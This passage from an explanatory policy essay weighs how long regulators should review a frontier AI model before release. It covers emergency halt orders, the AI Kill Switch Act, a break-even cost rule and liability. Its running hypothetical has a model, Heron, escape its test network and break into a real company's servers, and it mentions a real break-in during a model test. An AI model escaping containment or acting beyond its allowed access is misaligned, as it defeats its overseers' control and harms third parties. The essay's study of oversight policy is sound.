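Suppose that on day 12 Heron escapes from the test network and enters a real company's servers. Any two evaluators can report this directly to the director, who can order the developer to stop all use of the model, including the developer's own use. The order lasts 14 days. The full committee must meet within three days, and the director can renew the order only after publishing the committee's advice. The developer can challenge the order in court. Senate negotiators reportedly planned to include the same right in their own AI bill.

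The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a similar order but might not apply to Heron. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Homeland Security Department, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Heron's escape meets neither condition, and the real break-in at Hugging Face that preceded the bill apparently doesn't either, because it began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

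An emergency can also be a reason to release a model sooner. If criminals began exploiting a flaw that Heron could help to repair, the director could give named defenders access to Heron on day 12 while the review of its wider release continued. The committee would examine both kinds of order afterwards, because an official could otherwise declare an emergency to avoid the committee whenever its advice seemed likely to be unwelcome.

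### When the wait is worth its cost

A simple rule can help to set the length of a review. The review pays if:

(fall in the chance of serious harm × size of the harm) > (daily cost of waiting × number of days)

Suppose that reviewing Heron lowers the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by two percentage points, and that each day of waiting costs $3 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. The expected saving is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, so the review is worth its cost if it takes less than about 67 days. The 45-day review costs $135 million, which leaves an expected net benefit of $65 million.

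The answer depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well.

| Fall in the chance of harm | Size of the harm | Daily cost of waiting | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $10 billion | $3 million | 67 days |
| 1 percentage point | $10 billion | $3 million | 33 days |
| 0.2 percentage points | $10 billion | $3 million | 7 days |
| 2 percentage points | $10 billion | $10 million | 20 days |
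| 2 percentage points | $100 billion | $3 million | 667 days |

The reduction in the chance of harm is the hardest figure to estimate. The committee could ask each evaluator for a range before the tests and again afterwards, and publish both ranges. This would show whether the director's decision depended on one person's optimism, though it would not make the estimates accurate.

A review that passes the rule can still be too long. Suppose the first 30 days lower the chance of harm by 1.5 percentage points and the next 30 lower it by only 0.5. The full 60 days save $200 million and cost $180 million, a net gain of $20 million. But the first 30 days alone save $150 million and cost $90 million, a net gain of $60 million. With these figures, another day of review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of harm by at least 0.03 percentage points.

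The rule also adds up everyone's costs as if one person paid them all. Suppose the developer loses $2 million of the $3 million a day, its customers lose the rest, and the developer would pay for only $1 billion of the $10 billion in damage from an attack. The review is then worth $20 million to the developer, and after ten days it costs the developer more than that. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, its break-even point would be 100 days, which is longer than society's because the developer ignores its customers' losses.

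Liability can move a developer's interests closer to the public's. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the blueprint it examined stated liability only as a principle, without a workable standard.

The developer may keep using Heron for its own research during the wait. That reduces the company's losses from waiting but leaves part of the danger in place, as the escape on day 12 would show. If half of the two-point fall in the chance of harm depended on preventing accidents inside the company, a review that delayed only the public release would lower that chance by one point and break even at 33 days instead of 67. Extending the hold to internal use would recover the other point, but it would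 stop the developer from using Heron to find weaknesses in its own safeguards, unless the order exempted safety work, as Amodei proposes.

Delay can also have benefits that the rule would miss if the committee looked only at its own tests. Anthropic said that delaying its next model helped it move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. The number doesn't show how many were serious, or how many the company would have fixed without the delay.

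A rival's release can change the case for delay partway through a review. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If a competitor released an equally capable model without a review on day 20, criminals could use that one, and holding back Heron would prevent much less harm. Heron's developer would lose more money each day as customers left, so it would complain more about the delay. But the public would lose less by waiting, because those customers would have a similar tool.

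Amodei wants legislation partly because a law that applies the same review to every developer in the country deals with part of this problem. Such a law can't deal with a model from abroad. The director could shorten Heron's review when a foreign rival appeared, but she would first need to know that the two models were equally dangerous, and perhaps nobody would have tested the foreign one.
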